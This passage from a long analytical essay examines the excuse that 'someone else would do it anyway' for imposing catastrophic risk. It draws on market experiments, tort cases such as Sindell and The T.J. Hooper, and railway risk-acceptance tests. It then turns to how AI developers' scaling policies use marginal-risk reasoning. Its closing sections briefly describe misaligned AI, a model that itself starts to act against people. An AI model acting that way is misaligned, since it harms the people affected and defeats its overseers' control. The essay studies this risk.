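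This is the best evidence that people can act on the replacement claim without accepting it as a justification, but it has two weaknesses. Participants earned €2 if their answer matched the most common one in their session, so they were predicting other people's opinions. The question also described someone who accepts an offer in a market, but didn't specify that another trader would otherwise have accepted it. A person could call the trade inappropriate in general and still think it harmless when ten people are competing to make it.

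A clearer example is Andrew Fastow, the former chief financial officer of Enron, who went to prison for his part in the energy company's collapse. Falk and colleagues quote him as saying that if he had refused, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it". He compared the excuse to defending a murder by saying that someone else would have committed it. Fastow believed he would have been replaced and had acted accordingly, but he didn't think this made what he did right.

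A strong enough norm might also keep people from acting on the replacement claim. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested whether people use this claim to justify selfish choices. In the 2017 working paper of the same title, they reported that people were more inclined to choose selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place, but not where a social norm classed the selfish choice as immoral. In the published version, they claim only that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm can limit the use of this excuse.

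The caution seems justified, because Ziegler and colleagues' participants also recognised a norm against trading, yet nearly all of them traded. The two results are compatible if norms restrain people in some settings but not others. Competition may weaken the restraint, since a trader in the unlimited market could watch others take the money she had just declined.

Punishment is another way to measure judgement, because the judge gives up money to inflict it. In one version of Riehm and colleagues' market, each trader had an observer who could spend up to €3 to take away three times that amount from the trader. Most observers were willing to pay. In a 2015 experiment by Björn Bartling, Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy, group members voted in turn on whether to share money fairly, and the people who lost out gave the harshest punishment to the voter whose vote had decided the outcome. So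 people seem to consider the difference an act makes when they assign blame. They may think that someone who merely joins in has acted wrongly, but less badly than someone who decides the outcome.

### Excuses for taking the plane

In these experiments replacement was part of the rules. In *Excuse My Behavior*, Danzer and Holzmann (2025) only suggested an excuse, without changing the choices. Their 2,369 participants in Germany chose between a flight from Munich to Paris, which cost €85 and emitted 180 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and a train ticket, which cost €110 and emitted 24. They also chose between cheaper and less polluting versions of a T-shirt and a kilogram of apples. The trips were imaginary, but for one participant in five, a choice had financial consequences. Those who had picked the cheaper product received the difference in price, and for the others the experimenters paid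 a charity to reduce emissions.

One group read that the flight would take place anyway and that "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". Another read that it would take place anyway and that a seat might remain empty. A third group got only neutral facts, such as that tickets were still available, and a fourth got nothing. Compared with the fourth group, the choices changed by the following number of percentage points:

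| Cheaper, more polluting choice | "Someone else might" | "It might go to waste" |
|---|---|---|
| Flight | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| T-shirt | +5.4 (weak evidence) | +11.5 |
| Apples | no clear effect | +7.9 |

The neutral facts had no significant effect. These were early results, but in the finished version, in Holzmann's doctoral thesis *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (2026), both excuses again increased selfish choices and waste again had the larger effect.

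One of the two excuses depends on somebody else taking the seat and the other on nobody taking it, but in both the plane will fly whatever the passenger does. People may find this more persuasive than the thought of a particular substitute. If so, the fourth laboratory's staff might be persuaded more by hearing that the accelerator is already built and running than by hearing about a rival, although only a rival could reduce the risk they add.

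The excuses also affected how acceptable people thought the products were. On a scale from −2 to 2, "someone else might" raised the rating of the polluting T-shirt by 0.22 and of the polluting apples by 0.23. The neutral facts alone had raised the T-shirt's rating by 0.15, so the excuse did not account for its whole increase. Ratings and choices did not move together. More people chose the flight, although its rating did not clearly rise. The apples' rating rose, but the number of people choosing them did not.

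In Ziegler and colleagues' markets, people's behaviour changed but their standards did not. Here a single sentence changed some standards too. A laboratory that keeps saying others will do the same might therefore affect how its staff and the public judge the experiment, as well as whether it goes ahead.

Holzmann's second experiment found no sign that people who can be replaced are more in favour of regulation, although they might be expected to want rules that bind their substitutes too. Participants bought goods that caused emissions and then voted on whether to put a price on carbon. Some had a market to themselves, while others shared one with another buyer who could buy what they left. Sharing increased total emissions. It also lowered support for the carbon price, but only by five percentage points and only in one of three cases, when the revenue went into the general state budget.

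### What if everyone felt free to do it?

People may judge an act by what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it did, rather than by its own risk or the difference it makes. *The Logic of Universalization Guides Moral Judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) asked participants about a man who wants to use a new hook that catches more fish in a lake he shares with others. He would do no damage alone, or if only a few others used the hook too, but if many did, the fish would die out. The researchers varied how many others would like to use the hook, and participants were more inclined to think he acted wrongly when many would.

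Participants' judgements fit a simple model in which people imagine what would happen if everyone who wanted to do something felt free to do it. Children's judgements followed a similar pattern. Unlike Kant's test, the model only requires people to predict an outcome. It also avoids Glover's difficulty about how to describe the act, because it counts only the people who want to do it.

If people judge risks in the same way, they could accept a tiny risk from one laboratory but reject it from the same laboratory when many others want to take it too. Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of killing everyone. If only one laboratory wants to run it, the imagined total risk is one in a million, but if 10,000 want to, it is about 1%. Someone who universalises will object more strongly in the second case, even though the laboratory's stand-alone risk is the same in both, as is its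 marginal risk if the others all hold back.

Such a person's view of replacement is less clear. Everyone can buy a hook, but only one laboratory can have the free slot on the accelerator. If a hundred laboratories felt free to take the slot, one would get it and the world would face one more experiment, the same as if only one laboratory had wanted it. So someone who universalises wouldn't obviously condemn a laboratory for taking a slot its rivals are waiting for, but would condemn a practice in which each laboratory builds its own accelerator because the others are doing so.

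### How people judge extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's comparison to 2,507 people, who were members of the British and US public and British students. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Nearly all ranked extinction as the worst outcome. But most thought the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying was greater than the difference between 80% dying and extinction, as Parfit had predicted. Fewer than a quarter thought the second difference was greater.

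Participants' answers depended heavily on what they were thinking about. More of them found extinction uniquely bad if it resulted from sterilisation, which kills nobody, or if the researchers told them to consider the long-term consequences. About three quarters found it uniquely bad when survival would have led to a very good future. Schubert and colleagues infer that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering.

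Someone who thinks this way will probably judge the fourth laboratory by the 150 million expected deaths among people now alive, if she thinks about expected deaths at all. She is unlikely to add the trillion or more future lives that a believer in a long future would count, which makes the experiment easier to justify by its benefits. Leaving out those lives doesn't affect whether she uses the marginal or the absolute framing, since either can count only present people. The participants also compared outcomes rather than acts, so their answers don't settle whether it is wrong to risk an extinction that somebody else might cause anyway.

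### From mice to humanity

None of these experiments presented people with a catastrophic risk and varied its description. In a simple direct test, all participants would read about the same fourth laboratory. Some would learn that its experiment has a 2% chance of killing everyone, others that the experiment raises an existing risk from 5.88% to 7.76%, and others that a rival will run an identical experiment if this laboratory doesn't. They would then say whether the laboratory may go ahead and whether they would go ahead in its place. Without such a test, any prediction of their answers has to rely on studies of harms that are much smaller and of a different kind.

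Some of the differences suggest that people would be more careful about extinction. A participant who lets a mouse die gains €10 and faces no danger, while a scientist who causes human extinction dies too. The norm against killing people is also far stronger than any norm about mice or donations, and Bartling and Özdemir's results tentatively suggest that people rely on the excuse less when a norm is clear.

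Other differences point the opposite way. The harm in the experiments was hard to overlook. Ziegler and colleagues reminded traders of the cancelled donation after every trade. A laboratory's experiment will most likely harm nobody, so its scientists can go ahead, see no harm and feel that they were right. Bartling and colleagues' results suggest that people become less scrupulous when they make the same choice repeatedly, and a series of laboratory experiments that end well could have a similar effect. Scientists may also have a career at stake, which is worth much more than €10.

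The effect of expectations seems most likely to carry over. People were more willing to do harm when they thought others would do it anyway, whether the harm was to mice, sick children or the climate. The effect was about five percentage points in the survey about flights, but in one market it was large enough that scruples stopped mattering, so no one can say how large it would be among a few laboratories that know each other.

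Participants in the groups of eight could be fairly sure that someone would take the money, because people like them usually do. A laboratory has far fewer rivals and knows less about each. If its scientists are swayed as easily as these participants were by the expectation that someone else will act, they may run an experiment that nobody else would have run.

### Are these judgements evidence?

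Even a perfect survey would show only what people think. Some philosophers treat considered judgements about cases as data that a moral theory must explain, much as Williams does with George. Others think many of these judgements are by-products of how the mind works and no guide to what is right.

The sceptics can point to how badly people cope with large numbers. In a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seem to have pictured a single oil-soaked bird and based their answer on how they felt about it. They have similar trouble with small probabilities, as Elga and colleagues found with extinction risks.

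People's feelings about risk are insensitive to numbers, so it is unwise to dismiss the 1.88 percentage points added by the fourth laboratory, or the 0.64 added by the last reckless actor, just because they feel negligible. It is also unwise to condemn an experiment with a 2% risk and one with a one in a billion risk equally just because they feel equally outrageous.

Peter Singer argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that many of our reactions to moral cases evolved in small groups, where people could hurt each other only at close range, and that we should give these reactions little weight. No one in those groups could have killed everybody on Earth. On this view, we should set intuition aside and work out the consequences, and doing so would favour the marginal framing. A common reply is that working out the consequences also depends on intuitions, such as that every death counts equally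 or that a 2% chance of a death is a fiftieth as bad as the death.

A deontologist can also answer that the judgements she relies on have little to do with the size of the risk. Anyone can see, without calculating anything, that a man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour wrongs him. If people would say the same whether the revolver had six chambers or fifty, that may be because the wrong doesn't vary much with the number of chambers. But she still has to decide how small a risk must be before imposing it is no longer wrong, and people's reactions to that kind of question are unreliable.

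What people stand to gain also affects how much weight their judgments deserve. The traders in Ziegler and colleagues' study could make money from each trade, so their conduct is poor evidence that trading was right. Their later judgment that trading was inappropriate is more credible, because it went against what most of them had just done. For the same reason, a laboratory's confidence that it is justified in going ahead deserves less weight than the opinion of people who would share the danger but not the prestige.

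A consequentialist can accept that people sincerely reject the excuse "someone else would have done it" and still deny that this counts against consequentialism. In daily life the claim is often false, and the people who make it usually want something. Parents and courts would therefore have good reason to teach everyone to distrust it, and that distrust might well persist when a philosopher or an experimenter stipulates that the claim is true. A deontologist would say instead that people see something wrong in the act itself. An experiment could compare the two explanations by making it more and more certain that someone else would do the act, and checking each time that participants believe it. If their disapproval faded as their belief grew, it probably came from distrust of the claim. If they still condemned the act when they were sure that refusing would save no one, the consequentialist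 would need another explanation.

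## How have law and safety practice treated added risk?

Courts and regulators have long had to decide whether other people's conduct excuses a danger, so their rules are also evidence about considered moral judgement. Unlike participants in an experiment, judges have to hear both sides, give reasons and apply the precedent in later cases. But their rules also serve practical ends, such as compensating victims, so a court may reject an excuse without finding it morally worthless.

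### When someone else did the same

Someone suing for an injury normally has to show that the defendant caused it. Courts usually test this by asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. The marginal framing relies on the same comparison, but courts make it after the event. When two causes were each enough to produce the injury, as with Parfit's two gunmen, the test implies that neither caused it.

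The Supreme Court of Minnesota dealt with such a case in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co* (1920). Jacob Anderson claimed that a locomotive had set fire to a bog beside his land in August 1918. He said the fire smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great fires arrived. The railway company, relying on an earlier Wisconsin decision, argued that it owed him nothing if other fires of unknown origin would have destroyed the property anyway.

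The court refused to adopt that rule. If fires from two railway companies merge, both companies are liable, even though either fire would have been enough to cause the damage. The court held that a company is still liable when nobody knows where the other fire came from, as long as its own fire was "a material or substantial factor" in the damage. A company could escape liability only if a greater fire had swept over its own, so that its fire played no substantial part in the loss.

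On Anderson's account, the railway's fire burned his property before the greater fire reached it, which would make this a case of preemption. The trial judge told the jury that if the railway's fire had done the damage, nothing that happened afterwards released the company from liability. By that standard, the fourth laboratory could not defend itself by pointing out that a fifth was ready to take its place.

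However, the court relied partly on a state law that made railways pay for fires started by their engines, even if the railways had taken every care. The judges thought the result would be the same without that law. Still, the decision settles only who must pay for a fire and doesn't address whether running the locomotive was wrong.

In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit considered whether common practice in a trade can excuse the lack of a precaution. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed a forecast that would have sent them to shelter. Only one company on that coast supplied its tugs with radios. Judge Learned Hand accepted that prudence usually means doing what most people in a trade do. But he added that a whole trade may be too slow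 to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so imperative that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

This famous remark went further than the case required, because there was no settled custom. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, and Hand concluded that those who had thought radios necessary were right and the rest "too slack". Later courts that cite the Second Circuit treat common practice as some evidence of what is reasonable, but not as a complete defence. The careful company therefore helped to set a higher standard, which applied even to the careless ones. The barges were also at fault, because they leaked and their pumps failed, but each tug still had to pay half the damages for the barge it lost.

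The tugs were also at fault under the marginal framing, since a radio would probably have saved the barges. The decision therefore counts against a laboratory that skips a safety measure because its rivals skip it, but it doesn't settle whether a laboratory may take a slot that a rival would otherwise have used.

The Supreme Court of California's decision in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) comes closer to that question. About 200 companies had made DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Judith Sindell alleged that she had developed a tumour because her mother took DES while pregnant with her. A generation later, she couldn't find out which company had made her mother's pills, so under the usual rule each company could argue that another had probably made them.

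The court had dealt with a smaller version of this problem before, when two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye, but nobody could tell which. The court made both pay. Sindell's case was harder because she had sued only a few of the 200 companies, and the one that made her mother's pills might not be among them. The court also refused to treat the companies as a group with a common plan, since manufacturers routinely copy each other's methods. Instead it made each company liable for a share of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless the company could prove that it hadn't made the pills. This rule applied only if the companies in court together accounted for a substantial part of the market.

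Under this rule, a company with 10% of the market pays about 10% of each victim's damages. Over many cases, its total payments roughly match the harm done by its own pills. Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause.

A company's market share can overstate the difference it made, though. According to Sindell's complaint, pharmacists used whichever brand they had in stock. If one company had withdrawn, its rivals would probably have sold the same drug to the same patients, so hardly any company added much harm. The court's formula makes no deduction for this. The court clearly rejected the replacement claim as a way to avoid paying, but its reasons were partly practical. It said that manufacturers can insure against such losses, and that making them pay encourages them to sell safer products.

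All these cases needed a survivor who could sue, and a laboratory whose dangerous experiment caused no harm would owe nothing. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a poor protection against extinction, and preventing it requires judging the risk beforehand, as safety regulators do.

### Three tests for a new system

European engineers have three well-known ways of deciding whether a new system is safe enough. Under the French test, *GAMAB* (short for a phrase meaning "overall at least as good"), a new railway system passes if it is at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. One hazard may therefore increase if others fall by at least as much. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar principle, "globally at least equivalent", in general risk management.

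The British test, *ALARP*, requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". It sorts risks into three bands: those at the top are intolerable, those in the middle are acceptable only if reducing them further isn't reasonably practicable, and those at the bottom need no further treatment. According to *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), an operator whose risk falls in the middle band therefore has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable and that reducing it further would be disproportionate. In 2001 guidance, Britain's Health and Safety Executive put the upper limit of the middle band for a member of the public at a one in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the upper limit of the lowest band at one in a million.

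The German test, *minimum endogenous mortality*, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, which in rich countries is children aged about five to 15. The railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at one death per 5,000 people a year. It assumes that a person may be exposed to 20 technical systems and allows each a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year.

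If the fourth laboratory's whole 2% risk fell within one year, the three tests would give these results:

| Test | Limit on the yearly risk to a member of the public | Result for the fourth laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB | The risk of the existing system | Passes, if the other laboratories are the existing system |
| ALARP | 1 in 10,000 at most, and lower if reasonably practicable | 200 times too dangerous |
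| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 | 2,000 times too dangerous |

GAMAB is comparative, while the other two set a fixed limit on each system's own risk, much as the absolute framing would. Regulators use both kinds. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) notes that European rail rules let an applicant rely on one or more principles for accepting a risk. *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) describes two possible routes to approval for equipment that automatically sounds a train's horn and applies its brakes. The developer can compare the equipment with a reference system or calculate the chance of a fatal accident directly. On the second route, the hourly chance must be below one in 10 million for an accident that kills one person and below one in a billion for an accident that kills more.

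### When a comparison is fair

When a regulator approves a new railway because it is as safe as the old one, the regulator has usually already accepted the old one's risk. The old railway has a known accident record, and its passengers know roughly what risk they are taking. Nobody has accepted the three laboratories' experiments in this way. If an existing system should never have been allowed, the fact that a new one is no more dangerous is a poor reason to approve it.

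It also matters who makes the comparison. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. An aircraft manufacturer can't loosen the standard by predicting that a competitor will build a less safe aircraft. The fourth laboratory, by contrast, wants to choose its own baseline, estimate its rival's risk and then give itself approval.

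Somebody also has to control the total risk. When a new signalling system replaces an old one, passengers face one risk instead of two. A new railway line that replaces nothing still mainly endangers the people who travel on it or live beside it. But every laboratory endangers the same eight billion people. If each new laboratory only had to be as safe as the last, the hundredth would meet GAMAB as easily as the fourth, and the total risk would reach 87%.

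The German test deals with this by dividing a fixed amount of risk among an assumed 20 systems, though nobody checks whether there are more. Radiation protection limits the total more directly. The International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends that members of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all planned sources combined, excluding medical treatment, and no more than 0.3 from any one waste disposal site. People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts a year from natural sources. The commission doesn't count this background radiation toward an operator's total, but it doesn't let the operator cite it to justify exceeding the limits either.

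None of these limits was designed for a danger to everyone at once. If an experiment had a one in a million chance of causing extinction each year, each person's risk would be low enough for the bottom ALARP band, but the expected deaths would be 8,000 a year. The same 2001 British guidance has a separate standard for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds one in 5,000 a year. For 50 deaths, that limit equals 0.01 expected deaths a year. An extinction risk with the same expected deaths would be about one in 800 billion a year.

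Kent derives a still lower limit from British rules on nuclear waste. These required operators to keep reducing the risk to the most exposed group until it was below one in a million a year, and such an accident might kill about five people. Extinction would kill a world population of six billion, so the same expected number of deaths allows an extinction risk of about one in a million billion a year. Counting future generations would make the limit ten million times stricter. Kent concedes that such limits might prove unworkable and that benefits could justify relaxing them. The fourth laboratory's 2% is about 20 trillion times the looser of these two limits, so it would still exceed the limit even after a very large relaxation.

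### Three in a million

Physicists at Los Alamos in the 1940s were the first people to consider such a risk seriously. They wondered whether an atomic bomb might set off a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. In a report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen in the air to sustain such a reaction. They also mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and recommended further work.

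In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. He reportedly told her that he would have stopped the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Kent finds this puzzling, because the Los Alamos report contains no such estimate and no basis for deriving one. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Compton apparently never corrected Buck's article, so Kent infers that he probably did give her that figure.

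The figure is therefore worthless as an estimate of the danger, though it may show what risk Compton thought acceptable. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

As Buck reported it, Compton's limit on the chance that the tests themselves would destroy the world made no allowance for what Germany might do. In his memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), he wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending mankind. He could have argued instead that if a bomb could ignite the air, a German bomb would do it too, so American restraint would achieve little. That argument would have had some force in 1942, when many of the scientists feared that Germany was ahead. It would have had almost none by the first test in July 1945, because Germany had surrendered in May and no other country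 was close to testing a bomb.

### What cosmic rays can show

Physicists who assessed the collider at Brookhaven had a kind of evidence that the Los Alamos scientists didn't. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If the collider could produce a killer strangelet, some of these natural collisions should have produced one too, and the Moon would probably be gone. The Moon's survival is better evidence than the Earth's, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed.

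The strength of this evidence depends on how closely the natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. Brookhaven's own reviewers made several sets of assumptions about how strangelets would form and survive, and their limits on the risk over ten years ranged from about two in 100 billion to one in 100,000. The highest limit allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier version of their review had put that limit at about one in 10,000 and called it "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised the review, but he believes the American government had already approved the experiments partly on the basis of the earlier version.

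Even the revised limit was weaker than it looked. On the reviewers' most cautious assumptions, a one in 100,000 risk at the collider would mean that cosmic rays had produced about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon in its history. The Moon would then have had a 37% chance of escaping, so its survival hardly rules out a risk of that size. In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent adds that scientists normally ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, but that even a one in a million chance of error is alarming when the error could destroy the world. The reviewers were confident mainly because theory ruled strangelets out, and Kent didn't dispute that.

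CERN's 2008 safety review of the Large Hadron Collider also relied on evidence from cosmic rays. It estimated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced as many collisions as at least 100,000 of the collider's research programmes would. But a tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made by colliding beams might be slow enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop the fast black holes and have survived for a very long time.

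The physicists argue that if collisions like the collider's were dangerous, we would see the effects of natural ones on the Moon or the stars, so the collider's own risk must be very small. They use the natural collisions as evidence about that risk and do not subtract the danger of cosmic rays from it.

The "asteroid test", which Kent discusses under the argument of dominant risk, would instead accept an artificial extinction risk below about one in a billion a year, roughly the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity. But asteroid impacts are not evidence of whether a collider can make strangelets. They only make its risk look small by comparison, and people may be able to deflect asteroids anyway. Brookhaven might also have failed the test, since a limit of two in 100 million over ten years is two in a billion a year, about twice the threshold.

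A laboratory that points to its rivals is usually making the second kind of argument. If three others plan experiments with a 2% risk, their plans are no evidence that a fourth experiment is safe, and may show only that all four groups of scientists are willing to take that risk.

Rivals' completed experiments could be evidence about the risk only if they tested the same danger, and even then the evidence would be weak. If three experiments each carried a 2% risk, there would be about a 94% chance that all three ended harmlessly. It would take about 150 harmless runs of the same experiment to give 95% confidence that the risk of each run was below 2%, and about three billion to give the same confidence that it was below one in a billion. Even a long record of harmless runs might be misleading, because nobody would have survived to record a failure.

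## How have AI developers and their critics used the argument?

The physicists at Brookhaven and CERN defended their colliders mainly by arguing that the machines were safe. AI developers have a harder case to make. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their companies kept building more powerful systems. Some developers therefore also defend their work by pointing to what their rivals are doing. A developer deciding whether to train its next model is in much the same position as the fourth laboratory, except that it can sell the results and its rivals can learn from them.

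### From a promise to a comparison

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, setting out levels of AI capability and the precautions each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". That promise is close to the absolute framing, because it concerns the danger of the company's own models.

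The promise had an exception, though. In a footnote to version 2.2, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so put the world at serious risk, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the American government to regulate.

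Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, built the whole policy around this problem. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company calls it a collective action problem, because the total risk depends on several developers and none of them can make the world safe alone. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of precautions it expects to take whatever its competitors do and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally. It also says that its earlier policy ignored what other developers did. That overstates the change, because rivals' conduct already mattered in an emergency under the footnote, but it now also helps to determine what Anthropic promises.

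The case for the change is that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, wrote in a 2023 post, *We're Not Ready*, that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but that he was less certain a partial pause would be good.

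A pause by one developer makes the world more dangerous only if it changes what the others do. Suppose a careful developer and three rivals each impose an independent 2% risk of extinction. If the careful developer stops and the rivals' risks stay the same, the total falls from 7.76% to 5.88%. The pause would leave people worse off only if it raised each rival's risk above about 2.66%, an increase of a third. Anthropic worries about the effect on safety research, which may need access to the newest models and the money from selling them, and a loss of that research could explain such an increase. But a developer that stopped training could still study the models it already had, and its research protects people from its rivals' systems only if the rivals use it.

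Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The change therefore relies on Anthropic's forecast about its competitors, and Anthropic can affect whether that forecast comes true.

### What Anthropic has to disclose

Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, defines a *marginal risk analysis* as an argument that the risks from Anthropic's systems are "relatively lower when keeping in mind the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

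"Relatively lower" could mean that Anthropic adds less to the total risk because others have already endangered everyone, which is marginal risk in the usual sense. It could also mean that Anthropic's risk looks small compared with theirs. That is Kent's argument of dominant risk, which the marginal framing doesn't support.

The argument also relies heavily on the word "unavoidably", but some of the risks Anthropic's rivals pose may depend on what Anthropic releases, how fast it moves and what it offers in negotiations.

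Anthropic has placed several conditions on this kind of argument. In the Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months, it has to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from everyone's models together. If it judges that the industry-wide risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, it also has to report:

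- what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and precautions, compared with its own
- how that comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models in use or developing more capable ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation, including its dealings with policymakers and other developers.

The last item helps test the word "unavoidably", because a company that had never tried to change its rivals' plans would have to publish that fact. But a list of meetings and speeches wouldn't show whether the company had offered to stop if its rivals did.

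Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then send it to the board. If a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. The trust, which chooses some of Anthropic's directors, provides a real check because its members have no financial stake in the company.

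However, Anthropic's staff write the report, estimate the competitors' risks, and judge whether the total is high enough for the extra rules to apply and whether the comparison played a "major role". At each step, the company has a commercial reason to find that its own addition is small, or that it didn't need the argument at all. Relying on a marginal risk analysis doesn't by itself trigger an external review. Anthropic must obtain one if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that an outsider would need to judge the risk.

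### When the leader has to wait

Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on what its rivals do. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

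This promise answers one objection to the argument from rivals, which is that a company might go on using it after leaving its rivals behind. But the promise applies when Anthropic has least to lose by being cautious. It doesn't apply in a close race, which is more dangerous than a less close one in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, provided every team knows how capable the others are. It also doesn't apply when Anthropic is unsure how far behind its rivals are, because it has to wait only if it has clear evidence of a lead.

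Anthropic's second promise applies only if every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay if necessary. This resembles the stag hunt, but with more hunters. A single secretive competitor would release Anthropic from the promise. If five competitors had to make this argument, and each had an independent 90% chance of doing so, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did.

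A third commitment is weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic can still be more careful than it has promised. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The policy therefore does not force the company to race, but a freedom to pause gives competitors little to rely on when they decide what to do.

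### Other companies' baselines

OpenAI included a similar clause in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with a dangerous capability but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

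The clause is stricter than Anthropic's definition in one way, since it requires an actual release rather than a forecast that someone will soon build something dangerous. But it lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Suppose three companies have such a clause and a fourth releases a dangerous model with hardly any protection. The clause would let all three reduce their safeguards to slightly above the fourth company's level. Each might correctly say that its change made little difference, because criminals could already use the fourth company's model.

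This reasoning is more convincing for misuse than for loss of control. If a terrorist can get the same instructions from either of two models, blocking them in one may protect nobody. But if the danger is that a model will itself start to act against people, each additional model adds to the risk, even if a rival has already built a dangerous one. The fourth laboratory's experiment likewise added to the risk from the third's.

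Meta used a different baseline in its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025. It reserved its most serious category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and said it would stop developing such a model if it couldn't reduce the risk. On a natural reading, a model that gives terrorists nothing they couldn't get elsewhere doesn't fall into this category. If two companies released equally dangerous models at the same time, neither model would uniquely enable an attack, just as neither bullet uniquely causes the death in Parfit's case of the two gunmen. Neither company would therefore have to stop.

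A company can avoid this result by comparing its model with the world at a fixed date. Anthropic does this for one of its thresholds, which concerns whether a model could do work on new chemical or biological weapons that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. To illustrate "otherwise", Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release in 2026 therefore doesn't make Anthropic's model count as less capable. Although Anthropic judges a model's danger against this fixed baseline, it may still use a moving one when deciding whether to go ahead with the model.

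### The Risk Report of August 2026

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering the period to 15 July, gives some idea of how the company applies its policy. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). An AI is misaligned, roughly, if it acts in ways that a reasonable person who understood what was going on would object to.

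The most detailed account is *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review by thezvi (2026) in an independent newsletter. thezvi welcomes Anthropic's decision to consider both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist. Anthropic rated the risk as low for automated AI research and biological weapons, and concluded that the benefits of its continued work at the frontier outweigh the harms.

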